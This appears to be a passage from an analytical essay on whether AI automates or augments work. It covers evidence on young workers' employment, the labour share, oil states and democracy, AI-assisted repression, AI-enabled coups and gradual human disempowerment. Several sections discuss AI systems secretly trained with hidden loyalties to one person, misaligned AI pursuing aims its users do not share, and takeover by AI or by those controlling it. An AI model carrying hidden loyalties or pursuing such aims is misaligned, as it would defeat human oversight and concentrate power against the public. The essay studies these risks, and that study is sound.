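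That is some evidence that the industry leans towards automation, as Acemoglu and colleagues believe. But a machine won't necessarily take over a task that someone does alone. Novelists work alone, and the word processor helped them without replacing them.

The result can also depend on the scoring rule. *The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (2023) adapts Autor and colleagues' measures to AI patents, but also tries a rule based on the average and spread of the scores for a job's tasks. Under this kind of rule, a job is classed as suited to automation if AI can do nearly all of its tasks, and to augmentation if AI can do only some of them. Better AI could then move a job from augmentation to automation even if developers' aims stayed the same.

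Chen and Wang (2024), in *Displacement or Augmentation?*, used records of individual workers' skills and job moves to study what happened to workers as US firms patented AI between 2007 and 2023. They found that AI for engagement, learning or creativity augmented labour, while AI for perception displaced it. This can help forecasters judge which inventions threaten jobs, but it is weak evidence about intent, because an engineer who patents a system for recognising tumours may want to help radiologists. Morse and Nain (2026) add that the growth they associate with firms absorbing AI innovations came from new products and processes, and not primarily from automation. So even if most AI patents describe automation, most of the economic gain could come from other sources.

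Patent text is poor evidence of intent. Lawyers write patents to show that an invention is new and to stop rivals from copying it, so they rarely have reason to explain whether it is meant to replace workers. Some patents do include a statement that a machine reduces the need for skilled operators, which would be useful evidence. But Autor and colleagues' method uses the whole document, which mixes that statement with pages about gears or circuits. Patents also leave out inventions that firms keep secret and those that inventors give away or never protect, such as the first electronic spreadsheet.

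The subjects of patents also depend on what technology makes possible. NBER's *Technological Advance and Labor Demand* (2026) reports that the share of new patents related to manual tasks fell sharply between 1850 and 2010. This is probably because electricity and computers gave inventors other things to invent, rather than because inventors became more sympathetic to manual workers.

### Young workers in the payroll data

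The best-known evidence on generative AI comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time American workers each month from January 2021 to June 2026. They kept the same firms throughout so that new ADP customers wouldn't look like new jobs. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do.

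There was no sign of widespread job losses in the sample. Total employment rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It rose by about 4% even in the most exposed group of occupations.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the most exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 in 2022). Older workers had no comparable gap.

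Without adjusting for shocks to individual firms, the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. The August 2026 update's headline figure is the unadjusted 19%, while the earlier headline figures of 13% and 16% were adjusted, so comparing them overstates how much the gap widened.

Employers created the gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. This fits Anthropic's interviews, in which far more companies described reduced hiring than staff losses. Base pay hardly changed, even for new recruits. Pay may take longer to adjust, or AI may be removing both expert tasks, which tends to lower pay, and simple tasks, which tends to raise it. The data also omit bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of pay in exposed occupations.

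### Does the difference between automation and augmentation survive?

In the earlier version of the study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported that the changes were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than augments it. They used Anthropic's records of Claude conversations, which label each use as automation or augmentation. This is the most direct test of the third link for modern AI, so it matters whether the result held up with new data.

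The link between automated use of AI and lower employment growth among young workers held with later data. Based on Anthropic's figures from March 2025, employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 was about 9.8 percentage points lower in an occupation with automated use one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between occupations). With releases from September 2025 to April 2026, the figure was 8.4 points. In both cases the association was much weaker for workers over 30.

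The evidence for augmentation is weaker. In the March 2025 data, young employment grew quickly in some of the occupations with the highest augmented share, but the pattern in the newer data is mixed. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues analyzed automation, augmentation and total use together, augmentation had no clear association with young employment in either dataset. It was associated with a gain of about 2.4 points for workers aged 41 to 49, and a smaller one for those over 50. The update therefore supports the claim that automated use is associated with less hiring of beginners, but not the claim that augmented use creates jobs for them.

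| One standard deviation more of each kind of use | Ages 22–25 | Ages 41–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated, March 2025 data | −9.8 points | −0.8 (unclear) |
| Automated, later data | −8.4 points | −0.8 (unclear) |
| Augmented, March 2025 data | +1.6 (unclear) | +2.4 points |
| Augmented, later data | −1.0 (unclear) | +2.4 points |

These differences are large for young workers, but employment growth varies across occupations for many other reasons. Across some 620 occupations, the estimates imply a correlation between automation and employment growth of only about −0.2 for young workers and close to zero for workers in their forties. These correlations are rough conversions from the published margins of error. Any mistakes in Claude's labels would make the measured relationship weaker than the true one.

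It is also uncertain whether automated use caused young workers' employment in exposed jobs to fall behind. The lag began after 2022, but the first usage figures date from 2025. An employer that had already stopped hiring juniors might have asked its remaining staff to give the juniors' tasks to Claude, which would make automated use partly a result of the hiring cut.

### Reasons to doubt the 19%

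Education is the biggest complication. Exposed jobs tend to require degrees, and the pandemic disrupted the education of people now in their early twenties. In the longer-running sample, employment of young workers fell by 18 points in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap shrank to 9 points. In the sample that starts in 2021, the same adjustment reduced the gap from 19 points to 6, and the remaining gap could easily be due to chance.

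Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without an adjustment for education as the ends of a range, which seems fair because it isn't obvious which is better. Adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect if AI is good at what universities teach. But if something else hurt young graduates, the unadjusted estimate wrongly includes that harm in AI's effect.

Exposed jobs were also on an unusual path before ChatGPT. Young people's employment in them rose 13 points relative to other jobs early in the pandemic and has since fallen by about 30. The end of that boom explains only some of the fall, because relative employment was back to its old level by late 2022 and kept falling for more than three years. High interest rates don't explain it well either, since the decline continued after rates came down. Adjusting for remote work makes little difference in the ADP data,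 although the economists Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler attribute much of the decline in junior hiring to it.

The most serious doubt is whether the figure applies to the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 in the government's American Community Survey, where it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two sources show similar gaps for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where exposed young workers did much better in the survey. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain only part of this difference. The ADP sample has few very small firms, so some of the missing young workers may have found similar jobs at employers outside it.

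Other evidence supports Brynjolfsson and colleagues. They cite Census Bureau research on administrative records that shows a similar pattern by age and industry. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs also fell most steeply in the states where people use Claude most. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found less hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain.

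### Evidence from Denmark

The best-known study to find almost no effect is *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025). It surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark in late 2023 and 2024, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. It ruled out average effects larger than 1% on either. The data predate agents that can work alone for hours, so they are little guide to the effects of such agents. The study also mostly covers people who already had jobs, so it could miss a drop in recruitment, which is where the American effect appears.

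The Danish and American findings can be reconciled. Most workers have kept their jobs, but some employers in occupations exposed to AI are probably hiring fewer beginners. AI's contribution to these changes is uncertain and could be close to zero in some countries.

### The labour share in 2026

The labour share is falling, as we would expect if automation were already transferring a lot of income from workers to owners. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics series for US nonfarm businesses, it reached a record low of about 53% in 2026.

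Nobody can yet say how much of the fall in labor's share of income is due to AI. The decline started long before ChatGPT, and the share also moves with the business cycle, because profits often grow faster than wages in a boom. In Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario, AI lowers the share by only 0.6 percentage points by 2030.

The gap in young employment could explain only a small fall in the labour share. Suppose workers aged 22 to 25 would normally earn 6% of all pay, and that 57% of their pay would come from the more exposed occupations, matching those occupations' share of young employment in the ADP sample. If AI caused the entire 19% shortfall and none of the missing workers found another job, total pay would be about 0.65% lower. With output unchanged, that would lower a labour share of 53% by roughly a third of a percentage point. The true effect is probably smaller, since the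 shortfall looks much less severe in national data and many of those people will have found other work.

AI could also lower the labour share without replacing anyone. For example, workers might receive 53 of the 100 units an economy produces. If companies that make AI chips then produce one more unit and pay a fifth of it to their staff, the labour share drops to about 52.7%, even though every worker keeps the same job and pay. The chip companies' owners gain income from the demand for computing power, not from automation. To distinguish this from automation, economists would need to check whether the labour share fell most in the industries that use AI to do people's work, and whether it fell after they began using it.

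## Whether people who are less needed lose political power

The fourth link is whether people lose political influence if employers and governments need them less. It is the hardest of the four to test, because no country has automated most of its work. The closest evidence comes from states that depend on oil revenue and from the history of how people won the vote.

### Why rulers share power

The usual argument is that rulers give people a say when they need something from those people that is hard to take by force. Governments need money, and taxpayers can ask for a parliament in return. Governments also need soldiers. In 1918 the British Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, lowered the age to 19 for those who had served in the war, and took the vote away from many conscientious objectors for five years.

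Governments need people to turn up for work, too. In March 1920 rebel troops seized Berlin and Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor of Germany. Civil servants ignored his orders, workers held a general strike, and he gave up after four days.

Being needed doesn't always bring power. More than nine in ten workers in Qatar are foreigners. The country couldn't run without them, yet they can't vote, and an employer can usually replace any one of them with another migrant. People can also have power without being needed for their work. Few pensioners in rich democracies have jobs, but politicians are very reluctant to cut pensions because so many pensioners vote.

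### Oil and democracy

A government that sells oil can fund itself without taxing its citizens much, and the oil industry employs few people. Political scientists call such countries rentier states. *Was the End of the Cold War the Beginning of the Oil Curse?* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2018) sums up the theory about them as "no taxation, no representation".

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested whether reliance on oil predicted less democracy five years later, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He measured reliance on oil as fuel exports divided by GDP, and scored democracy from 0 to 10. He controlled for the earlier democracy score, income, the Muslim share of the population, the year, and membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Reliance at the level of Angola, Nigeria and Kuwait, where fuel exports were worth about 45% of GDP, predicted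 a score about 1.5 points lower. A more typical difference in reliance (one standard deviation) predicted a score about half a point lower, which is a modest effect.

Exports of metals and other minerals were about as bad for democracy as oil exports, while countries that exported more food were slightly more democratic. Farming employs far more people than oil or mining for the same value of exports, so this fits the idea that rulers share power with people whose work they need. But farm exports also bring governments much less revenue, so we can't tell from this comparison whether rulers share power because they need people's work or because they need their taxes.

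Ross tested the tax explanation more directly. Governments that raised more of their revenue from taxes on incomes, profits, goods and services were more democratic a year later. When he took this into account, the estimated effect of oil on democracy fell by 17%, so taxation may explain about a sixth of that effect. Government spending, which can buy off opponents, explained even less. He also quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who wrote that heavy taxes in the Middle East had led to revolts but saw little evidence that taxes there had ever led people to demand accountable government.

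These results come largely from comparing different countries, and Kuwait differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) used records going back to 1800 to follow each country over time, and found that countries did not generally become less democratic as their income from oil and minerals grew. Ross had found a hint of this earlier, reporting in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he allowed for fixed differences between countries.

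Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data for *The big oil change* (2014). They accept that oil may have done no harm to democracy before the 1970s but find a pronounced effect since about 1980. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit until governments nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s, and rulers had money of their own only after that. The political scientist Ranjit Lall reached the same conclusion after filling gaps in the data with several sets of plausible estimates. Those gaps matter because the countries that don't publish statistics are often dictatorships.

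The timing matters for AI because most of its profit will go to companies, as the profit from oil once did. If Andersen and Ross are right, AI would free a government from depending on its citizens only once the government collected that profit through taxes or nationalisation. Until then, the companies' owners would be the ones who need other people less.

The best evidence for the fourth link may come from countries whose oil is running out. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examines 36 countries after their oil production peaked. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Democracy was spreading in much of the world at the time, so some would have changed anyway. But after 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points more than the general trend, and by about 20 points more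 among the larger producers. These governments presumably came to need their taxpayers more, although they didn't necessarily need more workers.

Latin America is an exception. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, the political scientist Thad Dunning found that the region's oil-rich countries had been more democratic on average than their neighbours. He argues that the rich in very unequal countries oppose democracy because they expect voters to tax them. Oil money can pay for schools and pensions instead, so the rich have less to fear. Public income from AI might reassure them in the same way.

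### What Norway can and can't tell us

Norway's fuel exports were worth 13% of its GDP in 1995. On Ross's average estimate, that should have lowered its democracy score by about half a point out of ten, but it remained one of the most democratic countries in the world. His model also implies that oil harms democracy more in poor countries. A new oil field with exports of $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93 points in a country of 20 million people with an average income of $800, but by only 0.16 points if the average income were $8,000.

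Norwegians already controlled their government when the first big oil discovery was made in 1969. They had had a constitution since 1814, and women and men had been able to vote on equal terms since 1913. Voters could therefore influence how the state used the oil money. The state puts its oil revenue into a fund that invests abroad, and under its budget rule it aims to spend only about 3% of the fund each year.

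That fits the conclusion of *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013) that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. Keeping a dictator in office is easier than turning a working democracy into a dictatorship. Established democracies might therefore cope with AI income much better than countries where people have yet to win any control over their government.

Norway is a poor test of what would happen if people weren't needed, though, because oil didn't replace its workers. Most adults have jobs, and the oil fund pays for only about a fifth to a quarter of the government's budget, so the state still depends heavily on people who work and pay tax. Norway's history suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall, but they might not survive as long if most voters had no labor or taxes to withhold from the government.

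### Riots and the right to vote

Rulers may also share power with people because they fear them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that European elites extended the vote in the 19th century to prevent revolution. A promise of higher wages or better poor relief wouldn't have been enough, because the elites could have broken it once the threat had passed. The vote gave people a way to enforce the promise. Brynjolfsson worries that promises to compensate workers for automation could be broken in the same way.

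In *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), Aidt and Jensen tested this theory on European countries between 1820 and 1938. They used revolutions in neighbouring countries to measure how threatened a government felt, because unrest and reform in the same country might share a cause. Governments were more likely to extend the vote after nearby revolutions.

The farm labourers who took part in England's Swing riots of 1830 and 1831 were losing winter work to threshing machines. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used newspaper advertisements to locate these machines and found that riots were much more likely in parishes that had them. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, found that politicians who favoured parliamentary reform did better in the 1831 election in constituencies with more riots within ten kilometres. Parliament passed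 the Great Reform Act the following year.

So people whom employers needed less still affected national politics, because they could burn hayricks and smash machines. But they gained little from it. The authorities hanged 19 rioters and shipped about 500 to Australia. The new voters were mainly middle-class men, and most farm labourers could not vote until 1884.

### Robots and voters in Europe

People who already have the vote can use it to respond to automation. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. A person's current job is a bad measure of exposure to robots, since someone who lost a factory job may now drive a van. So they estimated what job each person would probably have had before robots spread, how easily machines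 could do that job, and how fast the country was adopting robots. More exposed people were more likely to support radical-right parties, after allowing for their views on immigration and other cultural questions.

These voters had lost economic security without losing political influence, which counts against a strong version of the fourth link. Power would then spread more widely if they elected a party that compensates displaced workers, and become more concentrated if they elected one that weakens courts and the press. The study covers how people voted but not what the winners did in office.

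### When repression gets cheaper

Economists often assume that an elite facing protest weighs what it would lose by giving way against what it would lose through repression. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that repression harms factory owners more than it harms landowners, because unrest disrupts a factory more than a field. Automation changes how the losses from repression and giving way compare.

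Suppose an economy produces 100, and protesters demand a vote that would cost the elite 30 in taxes. Repression would cost 10 in police and soldiers, and strikers would respond by withholding half of what human work produces. If human work produces 60, repression costs 40 in total, so the elite does better to give way. If machines do so much that human work produces only 20, repression costs 20, and the elite does better to refuse. Refusing becomes the better choice once human work produces less than 40. If AI halves the cost of policing, that threshold rises to 50, so it is reached at an earlier stage of automation.

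Automation and repression can then reinforce each other. An elite that doesn't have to make concessions can automate more work without compensating anyone, and the next strike will cost it even less. The example leaves out sabotage of data centres and power lines, which could give people some leverage after strikes had stopped working. It also assumes that the elite acts together and cares only about money.

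*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that AI can make repression more effective. It combines news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with local governments' purchasing records. In the quarter after unrest, local police bought more facial-recognition AI and more high-resolution cameras.

Police buy facial-recognition AI where they expect trouble, so comparing places with and without it would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues instead used the weather, because local conditions such as thunder and rain affect whether people protest when there is unrest elsewhere in China. Where the police had one standard deviation more facial-recognition AI, weather that favoured protest had about a quarter less effect. Where they had also bought more cameras, the weather's effect fell by at least half. Cameras alone made no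 difference, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks, so the result probably isn't just a sign of better-run local government.

The estimate for facial recognition alone is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. The news reports also come from China, which censors its media, although the pattern was similar for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

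Police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought the technology, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. In the terms used for other workplaces, the technology automated some patrol work and augmented the desk officers. Whether the developer intended to automate or augment work makes little difference to a protester. The technology could also work even if the government needed the protester's labour as much as before.

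The purchases also helped the developers. Two years after its first contract with the police in an area of recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more pieces of software than it otherwise would have, an increase of almost 50%. Some were for businesses, so police contracts can help pay for software that a shop uses to serve its customers. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a research agenda for the social sciences, lists the ability to monitor and censor data in real time among AI's strengths, so the same concern extends to what people write.

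### Seizing power without many helpers

Anyone who wants to overthrow a government normally needs the help of people who might refuse. In August 1991, members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building for the leaders of a coup, and the coup soon collapsed. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this protection against coups by doing the work of soldiers and officials.

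They describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone at an AI company could secretly train its systems to be loyal to himself, and an army might then buy them without knowing about that loyalty. A small group with sole access to the most capable AI could use it to plan a coup, break into computer networks or design weapons. All of this could happen even if every AI system stayed under human control.

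A labour economist might not notice the danger. The United States has about 1.3 million people in its active-duty armed forces, less than 1% of the number in work. A government could automate all of their jobs with little effect on the labour share or the average wage, but it would then no longer need service members to agree to its orders.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to build AI that refuses to help with a coup, and to let outsiders inspect it for hidden loyalties. They also want several institutions to have access to the most capable systems, so that they can check one another. These design choices depend on a developer's intent, but not on whether it intends to automate or augment jobs. They can even conflict with human control, an aim that sounds safe and that Microsoft's draft code puts first, because an AI that obeyed every order from its authorised user would be very useful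 to a president who wanted to stay in office illegally.

Soldiers or civil servants have stopped many coups by refusing to take part, which supports part of this argument. The rest has less support because AI has not yet taken their place in any coup. An army of machines would still need maintenance, electricity and parts, and the people who supplied them might be able to refuse.

### A few people with many agents

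Augmentation can concentrate power if it makes a small group much more capable. If a company has 5,000 employees who each direct AI agents that do the work of 20 people, it can do what used to take 100,000 people. Even if the company has never dismissed anyone and every employee loves the tools, its leaders need the cooperation of only 5,000 people and may be able to choose employees who agree with them.

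Employees of AI companies have used their leverage before. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against its work on software to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse, although Palantir later took over the work. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and he was back in charge within five days. As the OpenAI case shows, employee power doesn't always limit a leader's. But both companies needed people who could easily find work elsewhere.

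Automated AI research would weaken that leverage. OpenAI aims to build an automated researcher by 2028. If it succeeds, a small number of people could direct most of the work of improving AI. Such a company might sell assistants to everyone else while automating its own research, so its products would be a poor guide to how much power its leaders were gaining.

A company that automated its research first might also pull far ahead of its rivals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that the computing power used in notable training runs had been growing by about 4.5 times a year. Better algorithms had an effect equivalent to multiplying that computing power by about another 3 each year, and improvements made after the main training run by perhaps 3 more. At those rates, a three-month lead is equivalent to having 2.5 times as much computing power as a rival. If automated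 research sped up the software improvements tenfold for everyone, while computing power grew at the old rate, the same lead would be equivalent to having about 350 times as much.

That calculation probably exaggerates the advantage. AI research requires experiments, and faster researchers would still have to wait for enough computing power to run them. Rivals could also shorten the lead by copying or stealing the best ideas. But even a much smaller advantage could be decisive in cyberattacks or weapons design. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats takeover by the people who control superintelligent AI as a separate danger from takeover by the AI itself. It recommends spreading data centres and the chip industry across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties.

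### Owning the computing power and the information

Whoever owns the machines that governments and businesses depend on can have power over them. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper on taxing AI, that a handful of countries have most of the advanced chips and almost all of the leading AI companies. Other countries have to rent what they need. Even if all their workers kept their jobs, their governments would still have to worry about losing access.

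Irwin and colleagues also think AI could turn ordinary countries into rentier states. They use a formula from Korinek and the economist Lee Lockwood for the most a government can raise by taxing work, as a share of GDP: (1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α)). Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how much taxable income from work shrinks as taxes rise. If ε is 1 and labour receives 60% of income, the maximum is 37.5% of GDP. If labour's share drops to 20%, the maximum falls to about 17%. The government would then have to find much of its money elsewhere, and most of that money would belong to the owners of AI.

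The comparison with oil states is useful, but Irwin and colleagues are wrong that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Most citizens of both countries live fairly comfortably but can't vote their rulers out, which better illustrates the risk. A government that shared AI profits generously could make people richer while leaving them with no say.

As a remedy, they propose taxing AI use in the customer's country rather than the data centre's, which would give poorer countries some of the revenue. Because the tax would apply only to final customers, a government would also have some reason to want its residents to have money to spend, though a weaker one than needing them to run the hospitals and railways.

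AI companies still need people for information. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that writers and researchers can't charge much for it because it costs almost nothing to copy. Most of the value therefore goes to companies large enough to gather and process the information. They propose that people who produce information negotiate as a group, as a union does. A novelist who withholds one book from an AI company has almost no leverage, but an association that could withhold most new novels might have a lot. This would be true whether the company was training an AI to help novelists or to replace them.

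### Who controls an AI company

A company's plans for its products don't determine who controls the company. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, October 2026) describes the arrangements in Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, which give public shareholders almost no control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, elects most of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by a company of their own.

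The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do so without losing that vote. If they owned 10% of Anthropic between them, they could give away all but 2% and still outvote everyone else. Their control ends if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, although the company's rules allow amendments.

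None of these rules covers whether Claude should replace workers or assist them. If Anthropic stopped selling agents and sold only tools for teaching people new skills, its founders would have the same votes. Meta has the more worker-friendly slogan, "invention, not automation", but its voting control is more concentrated than Anthropic's, with Mark Zuckerberg controlling about 60% of the votes.

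Concentrated control can make a company's stated aims more reliable, because the founders can turn down a profitable product without asking other shareholders. Anthropic's trust could also restrain the founders through the board. But their voting control would also let them change their minds about what Claude is for, and neither its users nor the workers it affects could vote on that.

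## What the answer means for gradual human disempowerment

Anthropic's founders can outvote its other shareholders, but their votes would be worth much less if competition left them only one way to keep the company alive. Kulveit and colleagues think almost everyone could end up in that position, including the people who run companies and governments. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
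2. People keep these systems working for them in two ways. They vote and choose what to buy, and the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, people lose much of both kinds of influence, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. These systems already reward some harmful behaviour, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
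5. The systems affect one another. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, which makes it easier to replace more.
6. If enough of the systems drift at once, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or affect what happens, and might not even be able to keep themselves alive.

Voting and buying are explicit control, because people use them deliberately. People also have influence through implicit alignment, which arises because institutions need them. A government that cared nothing for children would still have a reason to build schools if it needed engineers, taxpayers and literate soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this may matter more than voting, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it. Explicit control also depends on it, since most people have money to spend only because they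 work.

The history of oil states gives this some support, although slavery in the American South is a serious exception. The last step of the argument is the most speculative. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes losing influence from losing every realistic way to regain it, and notes that people can depend on AI without being disempowered.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, discussed it with the interviewer Rob Wiblin in August 2025. He puts the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70% to 80%. That figure covers more than gradual disempowerment. He thinks people will most likely be partly disempowered in this gradual way and then lose control of AI more suddenly.

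### Rich but without influence

People could lose influence while getting richer, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Suppose people direct £95 of the £100 spent in an economy, and AI systems direct the other £5. A generation later, people direct £190 and AI systems direct £570. People can buy twice as much, but the share of spending they direct has dropped from 95% to 25%. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better tools than ever for making and sharing art but little influence within the countries around them.

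Wages and GDP could both look healthy while this happened. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest tracking other figures, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

Absolute disempowerment means people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that is rich by the usual measures. AI systems might outbid them for land or energy, or firms might stop making things that only people buy. Duvenaud expects a long and comfortable period first, with cheap goods and luxury flats, until growth makes some basic resource scarce. Somebody might then ask why one family should have an acre of land and sunlight that could run millions of virtual beings.

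### A few people or nobody

When an oil-rich ruler ignores the public or a general seizes power, that person gains the influence that others lose. Kulveit and colleagues add the possibility that people lose influence and no person gains it. For example, a minister might sign laws that AI systems had drafted on the advice of other AI systems, because refusing would make the country fall behind its rivals.

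Tom Davidson, who also co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, doubts this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He agrees that most people could lose power if their work stopped being valuable. But he can't see how presidents and chief executives would lose it too, unless their AI systems were misaligned, meaning that the systems pursued aims their users didn't share. He argues that a few dozen leaders could coordinate, and that honest AI advisers would warn them of trouble. He guesses that everyone losing power to well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

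Jan Kulveit replied under the essay that an AI system could do what its developer wanted and still contribute to the problem, because formal power can stop being real power. For example, Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Medieval kings had a lot of say over customs duties and could spend the money, but the present king can't. Kulveit also asked whose wishes a government's AI would follow. If it served the state as an institution, the people in charge might rubber-stamp its decisions. If it served the president personally, the country would be turning into a dictatorship, and he expects officials and citizens would fight that.

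Another reader objected that kings didn't lose power quietly. Parliament's side executed Charles I and later drove out James II, and the monarchs who followed knew it. So the history supports Kulveit's point that a ruler can keep a title after losing the power behind it, but it is poor evidence that rulers can lose power without a fight.

One of Kulveit's co-authors gave Davidson a more direct answer. Leaders may see what is coming and accept it anyway, because they would rather be rich and powerful for a hundred years and let their AI take over afterwards. A leader who refused might lose to those who accepted. This is plausible, but power would be extremely concentrated throughout that century. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about what eventually happens to the people at the top, since both think everyone else could lose their influence.

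### Capital, votes and advisers

Ordinary people might keep some power even if nobody needed their work. Davidson points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. AI systems could invest for these owners, and governments could tax any income the AI systems kept. A government could also give everyone a fund, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns, so nobody would depend on a new handout each year.

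Kulveit answers that owners need the state to enforce their property rights, so people would rely on the state more just as it needed them less. Wages currently give people some protection against losing their property. If the government takes people's shares, someone who earns £30,000 from a job and £10,000 from shares loses a quarter of their income, while someone who gets the whole £40,000 from shares loses all of it.

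A co-author added that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their financial advice. Anthropic has since gone public, which shows that this restriction can end, but private investors had already made the early gains. Duvenaud makes a similar point about English aristocrats, who owned the land and knew the entrepreneurs but mostly missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution. He concedes that he has no decisive argument against the idea that people could collect a small share of the machine economy's income forever.

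People would probably also keep the vote, at least at first. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for depicting societies that slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the process. People do react to automation. For example, European voters exposed to robots turned to the radical right.

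Duvenaud expects opposition too, but thinks it will fail. He expects politicians to promise to protect jobs and then find that they can't slow automation without falling behind other countries. Governments facing millions of unemployed activists may then restrict protest. As Jedlička says, that would be a political conflict and not a smooth decline. It is hard to predict whether voters would lose or would win rules that couldn't have passed without the conflict.

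Honest AI advisers could help voters see which policies would weaken them. But another reply to Davidson points out that political leaders can already get good advice and often listen to bad advisers. AI advisers can also serve someone other than their users. *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (Lang, 2025) responds to a critic who fears that the powerful could use them to manipulate those users. Lang's proposed design should prevent third parties from interfering, but only if whoever builds and runs the adviser follows it.

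### What one developer's restraint could change

A developer's intent to replace or assist workers is relevant to the third step of the argument, where AI takes over human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues give it little weight. Like Barnett and colleagues, they expect competition to displace anyone who holds back, so one company's restraint would change little. They also say that disempowerment doesn't require a plan, because people and institutions can bring it about by following their own incentives. Even a developer determined to avoid harmful displacement would struggle to distinguish it from helpful augmentation. Kulveit and colleagues list how to do so as an open research question.

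Restraint by a leading developer could still delay the most advanced AI, but only by as long as its lead over its nearest rival. If that rival is six months behind, a two-year pause causes a delay of six months at most, unless the rival pauses too.

Davidson thinks more time will help people respond, because they will understand the problem better as it develops and have better AI to help them. Irwin and colleagues, who are more worried about waiting, want governments to tax AI use before those governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. A government that no longer needed its people might never pass such a tax. This suggests that a delay helps only if people use it to make changes.

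Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, simulated institutions that keep responding to visible crises and neglect people's ability to make decisions. Without safeguards, that ability fell too low to recover within 15 to 20 years. Letting people contest decisions and giving important problems a minimum of attention delayed this to 25 to 35 years but didn't prevent it. No country has been through this, so the dates reflect the equations Sahoo chose and aren't much use as a forecast. Sahoo's preferred remedies include protected budgets for long-term work and a requirement that people deliberate on the most important decisions. In most democracies, an extra decade would give voters at least two general elections in which to adopt them.

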